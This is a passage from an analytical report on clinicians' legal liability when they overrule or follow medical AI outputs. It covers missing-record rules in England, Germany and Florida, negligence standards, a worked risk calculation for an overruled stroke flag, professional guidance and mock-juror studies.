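When a note is missing, English courts can draw an adverse inference, a factual conclusion against the party responsible for the gap, but they do not presume negligence. The usual authority is *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet* (2010), a claim by the widow of a man who had lost his hearing after working on the defendant's ships. The company had a duty to measure the noise and never did. The trial judge dismissed the claim because she could not prove that her husband had regularly faced excessive noise for more than eight hours.

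The Court of Appeal reversed that decision. Lord Justice Longmore said that when a defendant's own breach has made proof difficult, "the court should judge a claimant's evidence benevolently and the defendant's evidence critically". He traced the idea to a 1721 case in which a pawnbroker failed to return a jewel that a chimney sweep had found. Nobody could value the missing jewel, so the court awarded the highest sum realistically possible.

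Patients have since tried to use *Keefe* in clinical claims, with mixed results. In the High Court case *Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan* (2012), an out-of-hours GP admitted negligence for not visiting a 75-year-old man with a back injury and numb legs. The man reached hospital about 37 hours late and was left with serious paralysis. He argued that prompt admission would have produced hourly records, and that without them he could not prove that his condition had worsened over the weekend.

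The judge accepted that the records would have existed but refused to draw the inference. He held that *Keefe* affects how much weight a court gives to evidence and leaves the burden of proof with the patient. The GP had no duty to take the hospital's hourly measurements himself. The patient could also have called the hospital doctors as witnesses, and the existing evidence suggested that his condition had been stable.

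Other judges have taken different positions. Bourne-Arton's *Claimant benevolence in a clinical negligence setting* cites *JAH v Burne* (2018) for leaning towards the claimant where the defendant's negligence created the uncertainty. It also cites *ZZZ v Yeovil* (2019), where the judge saw no need to rely on *Keefe* because experts could explain the disputed point. The stroke case looks more like *ZZZ*, since experts can read the scan.

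The Court of Appeal's *Alexander Johnstone -v- Fawcett's Garage* (2025) narrows the argument further. A widower claimed that his wife had developed mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, from working in an office near a garage workshop. The garage had no air-monitoring records, so he asked the court to adopt his expert's higher exposure figures. In a passage reproduced in Civil Litigation Brief's *Proving things 260* (2025), the judges refused because workshop measurements would not have settled how much less dust reached the office. They added that the principle matters most when the two sides give conflicting accounts and one side's failure to produce evidence has hampered the other.

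A note reading "AI flag considered, no bleed seen" would have shown that the radiologist considered the flag, but it too would not have shown whether a competent colleague would have found the bleed. The patient would also have to establish that the radiologist had a duty to write the note, because *Keefe* applies only if a breach of duty caused the gap in the record. If a court accepted that duty, it could look more critically at the radiologist's claim to have weighed the flag, but the patient would still have to prove the misreading.

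Even when a note exists, an English judge can disbelieve it. Clinical Negligence Blog's *Witnesses of fact* (2018) reports that in *Manzi v King's College Hospital* the Court of Appeal rejected any presumption that clinical records are reliable. In another appeal, reported in Counsel's *Synclair v East Lancashire Hospitals NHS Trust*, the court upheld a judge's finding that a ward-round note was inaccurate. Poor records can also harm the defence. The law firm Kingsley Napley writes in *Child's birth injury judgement highlights poor standards of medical record keeping* that poor records do not win a claim by themselves but tend to make a bad impression on judges.

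An English court may also draw an adverse inference if the trust doesn't call the radiologist to give evidence. The patient in *Manzi* asked the judge to draw one because a doctor had not testified. The judge declined, partly because that doctor's role was "tangential", according to Parklane Plowden's *Appeals, Clinical Records and Adverse Inferences*. That reason would not apply to the radiologist, who was the only person to read the stroke scan.

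### The German Civil Code

Koch (2014), in *Der Behandlungsvertrag in der Fallbearbeitung*, explains that a German Act of February 2013 added sections 630a to 630h, on the treatment contract, to the Civil Code. Section 630f requires the treating party to keep a patient file and make entries close to the time of treatment. The file must contain the measures and results that are medically essential for present and future care, including examinations, findings, diagnoses and treatments. The treating party must retain it for ten years after treatment ends.

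Under Section 630h(3), the court presumes that a medically necessary and essential measure did not take place if the file does not record it or if the treating side has not kept the file. Jura Online's *Vermutungen und Beweislastregeln*, a set of teaching slides, explains that a party facing a statutory presumption has to prove the opposite, and that casting doubt on the presumption is not enough.

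A Florida court presumes that the treatment was negligent, while a German court presumes only that a particular step did not happen. The German patient must still show that omitting the step was an error and that the error caused the injury.

Causation is easier for the patient to prove if the error was gross, meaning roughly one that no competent doctor should make. Section 630h(5) presumes that a gross error caused the injury if it was capable of doing so. Katzenmeier, in *Beweislast Dogmatik im Dienste von Gerechtigkeit, Rechtssicherheit und Rechtsentwicklung*, notes that the rule remains disputed, mainly because nobody has given it a convincing doctrinal basis. The rule could help the patient more than the missing-record presumption in the stroke case, where the drug's damage is hard to separate from the bleed's. If missing this bleed was a gross error, the defence would have to prove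 that the drug did not cause the injury.

German courts also consider the software that holds the record. In a 2021 case, an eye doctor's electronic file stated that she had dilated a patient's pupil with medication, which the patient disputed. The program let users change entries without leaving a trace. IWW's *Arzthaftung Dokumentationssoftware veraltet Arzt haftet* reports that the Federal Court of Justice (BGH), Germany's highest civil court, therefore refused to treat the entry as an indication that the examination had happened. Section 630f requires corrections to leave the original text and the date of the change visible. By contrast, the BGH's *Geburtsschaden* (2023), about an injury at birth, allowed a proper and timely paper record to count in the treating side's favour if it showed no sign of alteration or contradiction, though the judge must still weigh it with the other evidence.

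A German radiologist's careful written reason for overruling the flag could therefore carry little weight because of a program the hospital chose. *Rechtssichere digitale Dokumentation*, an article for doctors, says that many practice IT systems can solve the problem.

### Acts, observations and reasons

*Valcin*, *Keefe* and section 630h(3) all concern things that someone should have done or measured. No court appears to have decided whether any of them covers a clinician's unrecorded reason for overruling AI, so what follows is inference.

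A patient's best argument is that a clinician's reasons often include an observation. *Valcin* quotes an Alaska court that expected a surgeon to record everything of consequence that he did and "which his trained eye observed". Section 630f covers findings as well as procedures. The judge in *Shawe-Lincoln* thought the GP would have had to record any neurological symptoms he found if he had visited. Suppose the radiologist noticed a bright spot on the scan and decided it was calcium rather than blood. The spot is arguably a finding, and leaving it out of the record resembles the omissions that courts already deal with.

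Suppose instead that the radiologist saw nothing unusual and ignored the flag because the software had been wrong all month. "No bleed" is then a complete record of the finding. The record leaves out the radiologist's opinion of the software, which is harder to fit into any of the three rules. An expert can compare the reading with a competent radiologist's without knowing that opinion, and the next doctor to treat the patient may not need it.

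This matters less when there is no image to reread. A doctor who withdraws life support after an AI prediction may have had good reasons to agree with it, such as reflexes tested at the bedside, but nobody can repeat those tests after the patient has died. If the file does not record them, a German court could presume that a necessary test was not done, and a Florida court might shift the burden of proof if the patient's expert could not give an opinion without the results. Neither court would need a new rule about unrecorded reasons, because existing rules already cover unrecorded examinations.

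The stroke case could also involve an unrecorded act, if the radiologist claims to have looked at the images again after reading the flag but nobody recorded it. A German court would first ask an expert whether that second look was medically necessary and essential. If it was, the radiologist would have to prove that it happened, perhaps with the image-viewer log.

The table gives predictions of how the three systems would treat variations on the stroke case. The Florida column assumes the claim is brought in state court.

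| What is missing or unreliable | Florida | England | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reason for overruling the flag; the images survive | The patient must prove negligence, because an expert can still reread the scan | The patient must prove negligence; an inference is possible if the radiologist had a duty to record the reason | The patient must prove the misreading; the presumption covers only an unrecorded essential step |
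| The CT images, lost through the hospital's negligence | The defence may have to prove careful treatment if the patient's expert can't give an opinion | The patient keeps the burden, but the court may read the evidence in the patient's favour | The defence may have to disprove causation if the scan would probably have shown a bleed and ignoring it would have been a gross error |
| The report, deliberately changed after the injury | The judge can impose sanctions, and jurors may infer that the original was damaging | The judge can reject the report and disbelieve whoever changed it | The report loses its value as evidence for the defence |

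The disclosure duties and presumptions in the EU's new Product Liability Directive concern claims against producers of defective products, not a radiologist's notes.

### Poor records as a disciplinary matter

A regulator can act on poor records even if no patient was injured. In the United Kingdom, the General Medical Council's *Good medical practice* requires doctors to keep clear, accurate and legible records, made at the time or soon afterwards. It lists clinical findings and decisions among the usual contents of these records. New York's definition of professional misconduct includes failing to keep a record that accurately reflects the patient's evaluation and treatment.

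Florida comes closer to requiring a reason, since section 458.331 of its statutes allows discipline of a physician whose records do not justify the course of treatment. In the stroke case, that duty might apply more to the emergency physician who ordered t-PA than to the radiologist, although the emergency physician could cite the signed report of no bleed. A Florida doctor could therefore defeat the negligence claim because the missing reason caused no harm, and still face a complaint about the record.

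A single terse report from a night shift is unlikely to end a doctor's career, since a UK tribunal must find that the doctor's fitness to practise is impaired before it can suspend or remove them. But a doctor who left no reason in the file and then refuses to explain the decision also risks having that silence held against them. 1COR's *QMLR Autumn 2019 Issue 3* (2019) reports a case in which a doctor facing GMC proceedings claimed the common-law right to remain silent. The Divisional Court held that when a doctor has a case to answer and says nothing, a tribunal may draw inferences, including that the doctor has no answer.

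A doctor may add a reason later if they record when they wrote it. A radiologist who remembers the next morning why the flag seemed wrong can add a note with that morning's date and time. Presenting the same words as part of the 02:11 report would be dishonest, and regulators treat dishonesty far more seriously than an incomplete record.

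## Judging a clinician who followed or overruled the system

The rules on missing records determine who has to prove what, but the court must still decide whether the clinician fell below the standard of care. Whether the software was right does not answer that question. The stroke radiologist overruled a correct flag, and the surgeon who removed a healthy kidney followed a wrong rating, but a competent colleague might have done the same in either case.

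American courts have traditionally defined the standard of care by custom, meaning what physicians normally do. Some states now ask what a reasonable physician would do, as Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer note in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021). If most radiologists sign their first reading without going back to a flagged scan, the radiologist has a good defence under the custom test, but a jury applying the reasonable-physician test could find the habit itself unreasonable.

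### The Price, Gerke and Cohen scheme

*Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019), published in the medical journal JAMA, is the usual starting point for applying these rules to AI. It sorts cases into eight combinations, based on whether the AI recommended standard care, whether the recommendation was right for the patient, and whether the physician followed it.

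They restated the scheme in a chapter of the *Research Handbook on Health, AI and the Law* (2024), using an invented patient with chronic migraines. The physician will prescribe either the standard drug, which has moderate side effects, or a cancer drug that may reduce migraines dramatically but can have severe side effects, so experts discourage its use for migraine.

| AI recommends | Right for this patient? | Physician | Result | Liability likely? |
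|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard drug | Yes | Follows | Standard drug works | No |
| Standard drug | Yes | Rejects | Cancer drug injures the patient | Yes |
| Standard drug | No | Follows | Standard drug fails and the patient suffers injury | No |
| Standard drug | No | Rejects | Cancer drug works | No |
| Cancer drug | Yes | Follows | Cancer drug works | No |
| Cancer drug | Yes | Rejects | Standard drug fails and the patient suffers injury | No, though this could change |
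| Cancer drug | No | Follows | Cancer drug injures the patient | Yes, though this could change |
| Cancer drug | No | Rejects | Standard drug works | No |

The physician is likely to be liable in only two of the table's scenarios. In both, the physician gives the non-standard drug and it injures the patient. The AI advises against that drug in one and recommends it in the other, but liability is likely either way. A physician who gives the standard drug is probably not liable, even if it fails and the AI had correctly recommended the alternative.

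Suppose the AI recommends the cancer drug and the physician thinks it is probably right. She is likely to be liable if she prescribes the drug and it injures the patient, but probably not if she prescribes the standard drug and it fails, although the patient suffers either way. Her safest course is to act on the AI's advice only when it matches what she would have done anyway. Ridley's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* quotes Price and colleagues, who conclude that the "safest" use of medical AI is "as a confirmatory tool to support existing decision-making processes".

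They regard this as a flaw in the law. If software performs better than physicians, its recommendations must sometimes differ from their judgments, and physicians who ignore it whenever that happens lose most of its potential benefit. It can still save them time by finding the standard treatment faster. Gerke makes the same criticism in Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law*, where she says physicians may be discouraged from relying on correct advice that departs from standard care.

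The two rows marked as open to change depend on whether following AI becomes part of the standard of care. Price and colleagues expect that change to protect physicians who follow AI before it exposes those who reject it to liability. Their reason, quoted in HealthExec, is that the law of negligence is inherently conservative. Many US courts protect a physician who follows the practice of a "respectable minority" of the profession, even an outdated one. A physician who keeps prescribing the standard drug could therefore rely on that doctrine long after most colleagues had started following the software. The same doctrine would also protect physicians who follow the software, once enough of them do.

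According to the chapter, this will probably happen at different times for different uses. FDA clearance, recommendations from specialist societies and practice guidelines would all count as evidence, but a court would rely mainly on expert testimony about what competent physicians actually do. Blind obedience to the software is unlikely ever to be the standard. The chapter gives the example of software that recommends a very high dose of thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient with mild nausea.

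The scheme is a prediction about US law. Its 2024 restatement reported no known court decision on how AI changes the standard of care, and Rowland and colleagues call the scheme speculative until such decisions exist. Tobia and colleagues found that lay people, who sit on American juries, judge some of the eight cases differently.

### Why a diagnosis is harder to place

The stroke case is closest to the row where the AI correctly recommends standard care, the physician rejects its advice and the patient is injured. The flag was a reason to suspect bleeding, which rules out t-PA, and the radiologist overruled it. Under the scheme, liability would be likely.

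In the migraine example, everyone knows which drug is standard before the physician chooses, but in the stroke case the standard treatment can't be identified until the diagnosis is settled. The standard of care for the radiologist is therefore a competent reading of the scan.

A radiologist who missed an obvious bleed breached the standard of care whether or not the software flagged the scan. If no competent radiologist would have found the bleed even on a second look, there is no breach, even if the software flagged it. The flag matters most when a competent radiologist could miss the bleed at first but would find it on looking again, because the patient can then complain that the radiologist had a specific reason to look again and didn't. A missing rationale also matters most in this case, because the file cannot show whether the radiologist looked again.

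The same issue is simpler for the clinicians who followed the software. If surgeons normally remove a mass with that appearance without a biopsy, the kidney surgeon's software only confirmed standard care. If they normally take a biopsy first, the software's rating does little to justify skipping it. The doctor who withdrew life support would need to show that the bedside tests and the waiting period met ordinary practice without the model's prediction.

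### Bolam and Bolitho

*Bolam* is one of two decisions that English courts use to determine the standard of care. A patient was severely injured during electro-convulsive therapy that a doctor gave without relaxant drugs or manual restraint. Doctors at the time disagreed about whether to use either. The defendants were not negligent, because a responsible body of medical opinion accepted what they had done. A doctor can therefore defend a decision that many colleagues would not have made.

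*Bolitho* (1997) added a limit by requiring the supporting medical opinion to have a logical basis. Where a practice involves risks, the experts who defend it must have weighed them against the benefits. A judge can reject the opinion of eminent experts if it fails that test, but rarely does. The case concerned a child who died after doctors did not put a tube into his airway to help him breathe. The House of Lords found no negligence on the facts.

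Suppose the trust's expert testifies that many competent radiologists sign their first reading without rechecking the scan after an unexplained flag. That testimony would help the defence under *Bolam*. Under *Bolitho*, the patient's lawyer could ask whether those radiologists had considered what happens when the flag is right and the next step is t-PA. In *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, Berz (2026) cites *Marriott v West Midlands HA* (1999) as an example of this kind of scrutiny. The risk in that case was small, but the possible harm was serious enough to make failing to refer the patient logically indefensible.

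A doctor who follows guidance from NICE, the body that assesses treatments and technologies for the NHS, ordinarily has strong evidence of reasonable practice, while one who departs from an established protocol without explaining why risks a finding of breach. A radiologist who overruled the software without recording why would face the same risk if its output had the status of a protocol. Accuracy alone does not give an output that status, and Berz's article is largely about what would give it a similar one.

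### Whether better statistics create a duty to defer

Berz, a legal scholar at Oxford, accepts that some software outperforms the average physician. She concludes that under English law, the duty of care does not require a doctor to use such software or follow its recommendations on the basis of statistical superiority alone.

One reason is that clinicians often cannot tell how likely the software is to be wrong about a particular patient. A doctor may not know the details of a drug's trials but can rely on the drug having met clear standards of safety and efficacy. Berz argues that the regulatory marks on medical software do not yet provide comparable assurance. She cites research in which widely used hospital models missed up to two-thirds of critical injuries. Models trained on past records may also do badly with patients unlike those in the records.

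The comparison with the doctor is also uncertain, because software that outperforms the average radiologist may not outperform the one being judged, and developers rarely publish the figures needed to check. Berz would require a claimant to show that the software's superiority was decisive for this doctor and this patient. She also worries about fairness, because a rule of deferring to whichever performs better on average could improve results overall while harming patients with rare conditions or from minorities that the training data under-represents.

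On her account, liability for not following an output can arise only if three conditions hold:

- **Lawful and appropriate use.** The device has regulatory approval, and the clinician is using it within its intended scope and on a suitable patient.
- **Institutional endorsement.** A body such as NICE has endorsed the tool as part of responsible practice. Over time, general acceptance by the profession could replace formal endorsement.
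- **An interpretable output.** The clinician can understand in clinical terms why the software produced this result, for example from a map of the image areas that influenced it.

Even then, a doctor who departs from the output is not automatically negligent, but should have a clinically reasoned explanation. Berz takes a similar approach to doctors who decline to use an endorsed tool at all, and rejects "mere unease or anecdotal dissatisfaction" as a reason. A radiologist who ignored the flag because the software "had been wrong all month" would come close to giving that kind of reason. An audit of the month's flags would be much better evidence than the radiologist's impression of them.

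The stroke radiologist would probably have no duty to follow the flag, because "abnormal" without a location or a heat map is hardly interpretable. That result is the best reason to doubt the interpretability condition. A smoke alarm gives no explanation either, but that doesn't justify ignoring it. If reliable testing shows that a bleed is much more common in flagged scans, the flag is evidence of a bleed even when nobody knows how the software reached it. Making the duty depend on an explanation could also protect a clinician who ignores a good but opaque tool, and leave the patient worse off.

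In a 2019 passage that Berz quotes, Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau predicted that malpractice law would require the use of diagnostic machines in some areas once they were demonstrably better than people. They feared that physicians who always deferred to the software would lose the skill to notice when it deteriorated, for instance because the patient population had changed. Price and colleagues think such a legal requirement is unlikely in the near future, because the respectable-minority doctrine lets physicians keep practising as before.

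Much of the disagreement disappears if deferring to the system and checking one's own diagnosis are separate duties. An unexplained flag is a weak reason for a clinician to abandon a diagnosis but can be a strong reason to recheck it. Berz would expect a reasonable clinician at least to engage with a confident recommendation from a validated system, and she thinks that in grave cases the lack of a visible rationale may create a duty to investigate further.

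The same reasoning applies to clinicians who follow the software. Berz presumes that relying on an endorsed tool is reasonable, but that presumption weakens if the clinician uses the tool outside its scope, if nobody has validated it for patients like this one, or if other evidence contradicts it. Independent confirmation from an examination, a scan or a laboratory test restores the presumption, even if the software's output is opaque. The kidney surgeon's decision would be much easier to defend with a biopsy result than with the software's rating alone.

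### How often an overruled flag is right

The strength of a flag as a reason to act depends on numbers missing from the stroke vignette, so this example uses invented ones. Of 1,000 scans, 100 show a bleed. The software flags 95% of those and clears 90% of the rest, producing 95 true flags and 90 false ones. The false discovery rate, the share of flags that are wrong, is 90 out of 185, or 49%.

A radiologist reading the same scans misses 10% of the bleeds and wrongly reports a bleed on 2% of the scans without one. The calculation assumes that the radiologist's errors are independent of the software's, so the radiologist misses 10% of bleeds whether or not the software caught them, and is no more likely to wrongly report a bleed on a scan the software falsely flagged. Fractions of a scan are averages.

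| Software and radiologist | Bleed | No bleed | Total | Share with a bleed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, read as a bleed | 85.5 | 1.8 | 87.3 | 97.9% |
| Flagged, read as normal | 9.5 | 88.2 | 97.7 | 9.7% |
| Not flagged, read as a bleed | 4.5 | 16.2 | 20.7 | 21.7% |
| Not flagged, read as normal | 0.5 | 793.8 | 794.3 | 0.06% |

"Normal" here means only that the radiologist saw no bleed. The radiologist overrules about 98 flags and is right about 88 of them. That is a good record, and it could lead a radiologist to distrust the software. But 9.7% of the overruled flags are real bleeds, compared with 0.06% of the scans where neither the software nor the radiologist found one. A normal report is therefore about 150 times more likely to be wrong when it contradicts a flag.

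The flag and the radiologist's normal reading nearly cancel each other out. A flag is 9.5 times as common among patients with a bleed as among those without one (95% against 10%). A normal reading is 9.8 times as common among patients without a bleed as among those with one (98% against 10%). After both, the probability of a bleed is almost the same as the 10% it was before anyone looked at the scan.

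Real errors are rarely independent. Berz cites a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which groups combining people and AI were more accurate than either alone, because they tended to make different mistakes. This does not establish that their errors are independent, and a very faint bleed is probably hard for both to see. But assuming independence matters less than one might expect, because with the same overall error rates, the share of real bleeds among overruled flags must lie between 5.3% and 12.2%, however much the two sets of errors overlap. The lowest figure applies if the radiologist misses all five bleeds that the software missed and only five that it flagged, and wrongly reports a bleed only on scans that the software cleared.

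A more serious problem is that the radiologist in the running case saw the flag before reading the scan. The 9.7% applies only if the radiologist read the scan properly and the flag did not influence the reading. If the radiologist knew that about half the flags were false and dismissed this one without really looking at the scan, the probability of a bleed was 95 out of 185, or 51%. The signed report would be the same in both cases, and the audit log might be too, so a reviewer without the rationale cannot tell which probability applied.

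The software in the vignette reports any abnormality, but this calculation treats it as a bleed detector. If it also flagged old strokes and tumours, more of its flags would be false alarms for bleeding, and the 9.7% figure would be lower.

### When the remaining risk is too high to treat

Whether a 9.7% chance of a bleed is acceptable depends on what the doctors do next. Let p be the probability that the patient has a bleed, B the benefit of t-PA to a patient without one, and H the harm it does to a patient with one. Giving the drug produces an expected benefit of (1 − p) × B and an expected harm of p × H. The two are equal when:

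(1 − p) × B = p × H, so p = B / (B + H)

Above that value of p, giving the drug does more harm than good on average. If the harm is as large as the benefit, the threshold is 50%. If the harm is 20 times the benefit, another invented figure, the threshold is 1/21, or 4.8%.

When a radiologist overrules a flag, the remaining risk is about twice the level at which the expected harm of t-PA equals its expected benefit. If all 98 patients in that group received t-PA, about 88 would gain B each, for a total of 88B, and the other 9.5 would lose 20B each, for a total of 190B. Treating the group would therefore do more harm than good, even though the radiologist would be right about nine times in ten.

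Withholding the drug from the whole group would deny 88 patients a benefit they could have had. A further check would serve both groups better. If it caught slightly more than half of the 9.5 remaining bleeds and raised no new false alarms, the risk for the other patients would fall below 4.8% and they could have the drug. The check might be a second look, another scan or a second reader. It would use up part of the short time in which t-PA helps, so a check that took an hour could do more harm than good.

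The result depends heavily on two of the invented numbers. Treating without a check after overruling a flag would be justified if the harm were less than about nine times the benefit, or if fewer than about 5% of the scans showed a bleed, instead of 10%. A hospital using this method would need its own figures for both, and doctors might reasonably disagree about how to weigh a death against a lasting disability.

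If the report doesn't mention the flag, the emergency physician will estimate a lower risk of a bleed. The radiologist reports no bleed on 892 of the 1,000 scans, and ten of those patients have one. That is a risk of 1.1%, well below the threshold, so a physician who knows only the radiologist's finding has good reason to give the drug. A physician who also knew about the flag would put the risk at 9.7% and have reason to pause. Responsibility for the missing check therefore depends partly on whether the flag reached the person who ordered the drug.

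None of this would prove a breach in court, because the radiologist had no such table that night and, as Berz points out, judges are reluctant to decide individual cases from population figures. But the calculation could support an argument under *Bolitho*. If the trust's experts defend treating after an overruled flag without a further check, a judge can ask how they weighed the risk. They could correctly answer that overruled flags are usually wrong in this example, but that would be inadequate given the stakes. The same reasoning could be sensible for a clinician with less at stake, such as the endocrinologist with the thyroid nodule.

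### What professional bodies ask of a clinician who departs from the output

The most specific guidance comes from the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), which advises the boards that license and discipline US physicians. *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024) says that a physician who departs from an AI-recommended course of treatment should document the rationale and be prepared to defend it if the patient does badly. The FSMB adds that nobody can simply ignore a result the tool has produced, and that the record must show how the physician used or will use it.

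Clinicians also need a reason for following the system's output. According to the FSMB, a physician who follows a recommendation without a rationale may fall below the standard of care, even if the patient does well. This is stricter than negligence law, which requires an injury. The kidney surgeon could therefore face a complaint for relying on the software without explanation, even if the mass had been malignant.

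The FSMB expects that when physicians disagree with a recommendation, the reason will generally be that following it would not uphold the standard of care. This expectation makes sense for an unusual drug dose, and it pushes physicians towards the same cautious use of AI as the Price, Gerke and Cohen scheme. It suits the radiologist less well, because any reason the radiologist had was presumably about a fact, that the scan showed no bleed, rather than about proper treatment.

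The FSMB differs from Berz on opaque tools. It says boards should not disallow "black box" software outright, since patients may benefit from it. The physician need not explain step by step how the software works, but should offer a reasonable interpretation of how it reached its output and explain why following or ignoring that output meets the standard of care. A radiologist who sees only the word "abnormal" might have to guess what triggered the flag, such as an old scar. A note that the cause of the flag was unclear, and that a second look at the whole scan found no blood, would arguably be more useful than a confident guess.

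The FSMB's policy is guidance for state boards, which decide for themselves whether to discipline a physician. It is also likely to change. The FSMB has asked a new workgroup to draft recommendations or model guidelines on regulating AI tools (*Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup*, 19 May 2026).

In the United Kingdom, the General Medical Council (GMC) applies its existing professional standards to doctors' use of AI. Under the GMC's *Artificial intelligence and innovative technologies*, doctors are responsible for the decisions they make when using AI. The people who create, test and update a tool, including employers and developers, remain responsible for that work once the tool is in use. The radiologist would therefore answer for the reading and for any failure to record the decision properly, and the hospital for its part in testing or updating the software. The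 GMC regulates doctors but has no equivalent power to discipline a software company.

Other professional bodies also leave the final decision with the doctor. The Medical Council of New Zealand's *Guidance on using artificial intelligence in patient care*, a summary of guidance published in March 2026, says that doctors remain responsible for all their clinical decisions and actions. It also asks them to be satisfied that a tool is safe and suitable for the patient. The World Medical Association describes the physician as the final decision-maker. These statements identify who is responsible for the decision but give the radiologist little help with how much weight to put on an unexplained flag.

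Regulators have only begun to receive complaints. Patient Safety Learning, a UK charity, reports that the GMC received eight in 2025, each about a different doctor, and six in the first half of 2026, about five doctors. The GMC closed six of the 2025 complaints at initial screening and investigated the other two, one of which it has since closed. The counts do not show how many complaints, if any, concerned a doctor who overruled decision support.

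Sánchez cites a September 2026 opinion article by Sokol, which reports that NHS Resolution has received its first compensation claims identifying AI as a possible factor in a patient's care. Sokol advises clinicians to be able to give a reason for accepting or rejecting a recommendation beyond the fact that the software made it. The radiologist could point to what the scan showed, and the kidney surgeon could cite a biopsy.

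## How mock jurors judge clinicians who disagree with AI

In the United States, a lay jury usually decides whether a clinician met the standard of care, after hearing experts hired by each side. Verdicts on clinicians who used AI are still too rare to show a pattern, so researchers have asked members of the public to read an invented case and judge it as jurors. Their answers are the best evidence so far of how a jury might treat the stroke radiologist.

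### Missing a finding that the AI caught

The stroke vignette had already appeared in a larger experiment by the same researchers, published in NEJM AI in 2025. In that experiment, 652 people read about the missed bleed, and another 682 read about a radiologist who missed a lung cancer, which delayed treatment and led to the patient's death. The participants were US adults aged 18 to 89 whose primary language was English, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*.

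Each person read one of five versions and answered whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table shows the share who answered no, and so sided with the patient. The figures come from a radiology news site's report, AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

| What participants read | Missed bleed | Missed cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
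| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI caught it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI caught it, and 50% of its flags are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the AI caught the abnormality that the radiologist missed, the share of mock jurors siding with the patient was 17 percentage points higher for the bleed, and 13 or 14 points higher for the cancer, than when the radiologist used no AI. When the AI missed it too, jurors sided with the patient about as often as when the radiologist used no AI. The software could therefore strengthen the patient's case without giving the defence a comparable benefit. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* calls this effect an "AI penalty". The study's lead author, Michael Bernstein, says in the article that its size surprised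 the team.

Part of this penalty may be fair, since a flag is a reason to look again. But participants may also have wrongly taken the flag as proof that the bleed was easy to see. Software can pick up patterns that a competent radiologist would miss. A yes-or-no answer doesn't show how a participant reached it.

More than half of the participants sided with the patient even when the radiologist had used no AI, so some of the hostility to the radiologist is probably unrelated to AI. The participants all knew how badly the case had ended, as did the anaesthetists who judged their colleagues more harshly when the injury was permanent.

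### Telling jurors how often the AI is wrong

Participants in two versions learned one of the AI's error rates. When the AI had caught the bleed, they learned its false discovery rate, the share of scans it flags that are in fact normal. Learning that this rate was 50% reduced the share of participants siding with the patient from 72.9% to 48.8%, which was not significantly different from the result without AI. When the AI had missed the bleed, they learned its false omission rate, the share of scans it clears that are in fact abnormal. Learning that this rate was 1% reduced the share siding with the patient from 50% to 34%.

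The effects were smaller for the cancer. If the five groups were about equal in size, each had roughly 136 people, and drops of six or seven points could easily be due to chance. The researchers suggest that participants may have viewed the two diseases, or the severity of their outcomes, differently.

Bernstein's explanation is that people tend to think of AI as "magic" and become more sympathetic to a radiologist who contradicts it once they learn that it makes mistakes. That fits the 50% false discovery rate well but the false omission rate less well, because hearing that the AI is right about 99% of the scans it clears should make it seem more impressive. Participants may instead have reasoned that a bleed missed by such reliable software must have been hard to see.

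A false discovery rate of 50% also means that half of the flagged scans are abnormal, which is a strong reason to look again before giving a drug that makes bleeding worse. The rate is close to the invented 49% in the stroke calculation, where overruling a flag still left a risk too high to treat without a further check. Participants seem to have treated the 50% figure as an excuse for the radiologist, but a patient's lawyer could use it to argue that the radiologist was at fault.

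The experiment tested only rates expected to help the defence. If 5% of a tool's flags were wrong, telling jurors so might make the radiologist look worse. A false omission rate also means little unless jurors know how common the abnormality is. If 1% of scans contained a bleed, software that never flagged anything would have a false omission rate of 1%.

To use this defence, the stroke radiologist would need the tool's error rates for bleeding at that hospital.

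### Reading the scan twice

The 2026 experiment, published in *Nature Health*, kept the AI's flag correct and varied how the radiologist worked. Of the 142 people who read that the radiologist looked at the scan once, with the flag already visible, 106 (74.7%) found a breach. Of the 140 who read that the radiologist looked first without the AI and then again with it, 74 (52.9%) found one. In its release, the university described people in the single-read group as "almost 50% more likely" to side with the patient, but the figure calculated from the counts is 41%. The difference is 22 percentage points, though with samples of this size the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 33.

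The single-read result almost exactly matches the 72.9% from the year before. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) notes that the double-read result is close to the 56.3% for a radiologist who used no AI. In this vignette, reading the scan twice removed most or all of the AI penalty, even though the radiologist's mistake and the patient's injury were the same.

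Penn State notes that the researchers did not study why. Participants might have been impressed that the double-read radiologist looked at the scan twice, or that the radiologist formed an opinion before seeing the AI's flag. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* acknowledges that an initial reading without AI might be enough. Testing a radiologist who looked twice with the flag visible both times would help separate the two explanations.

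The experiment measured how people judge a radiologist. It does not show whether reading before seeing the AI's output makes patients safer, or whether a double read would protect a radiologist when the AI also misses the abnormality.

### Following or rejecting treatment advice

The Price, Gerke and Cohen scheme predicts that a physician who gives standard care is usually safe from liability, even against the AI's advice. Tobia and colleagues tested four of its eight combinations in March 2020. In their vignette, a hospital routinely uses an AI system to recommend chemotherapy doses. For a woman with ovarian cancer, the system recommends either the standard dose of 900 mg every three weeks or a non-standard dose of 4,500 mg. The physician accepts or rejects the advice, and the treatment harms the patient in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could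 have made that decision, with higher ratings meaning a more reasonable decision.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment with American and German adults in 2023, and also recruited German physicians in 2023 and 2024. They reported the results in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026). The team included all three researchers from the original study. The table lists the average ratings by the dose the patient received.

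| Dose given | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, as the AI advised | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard, against the AI's advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
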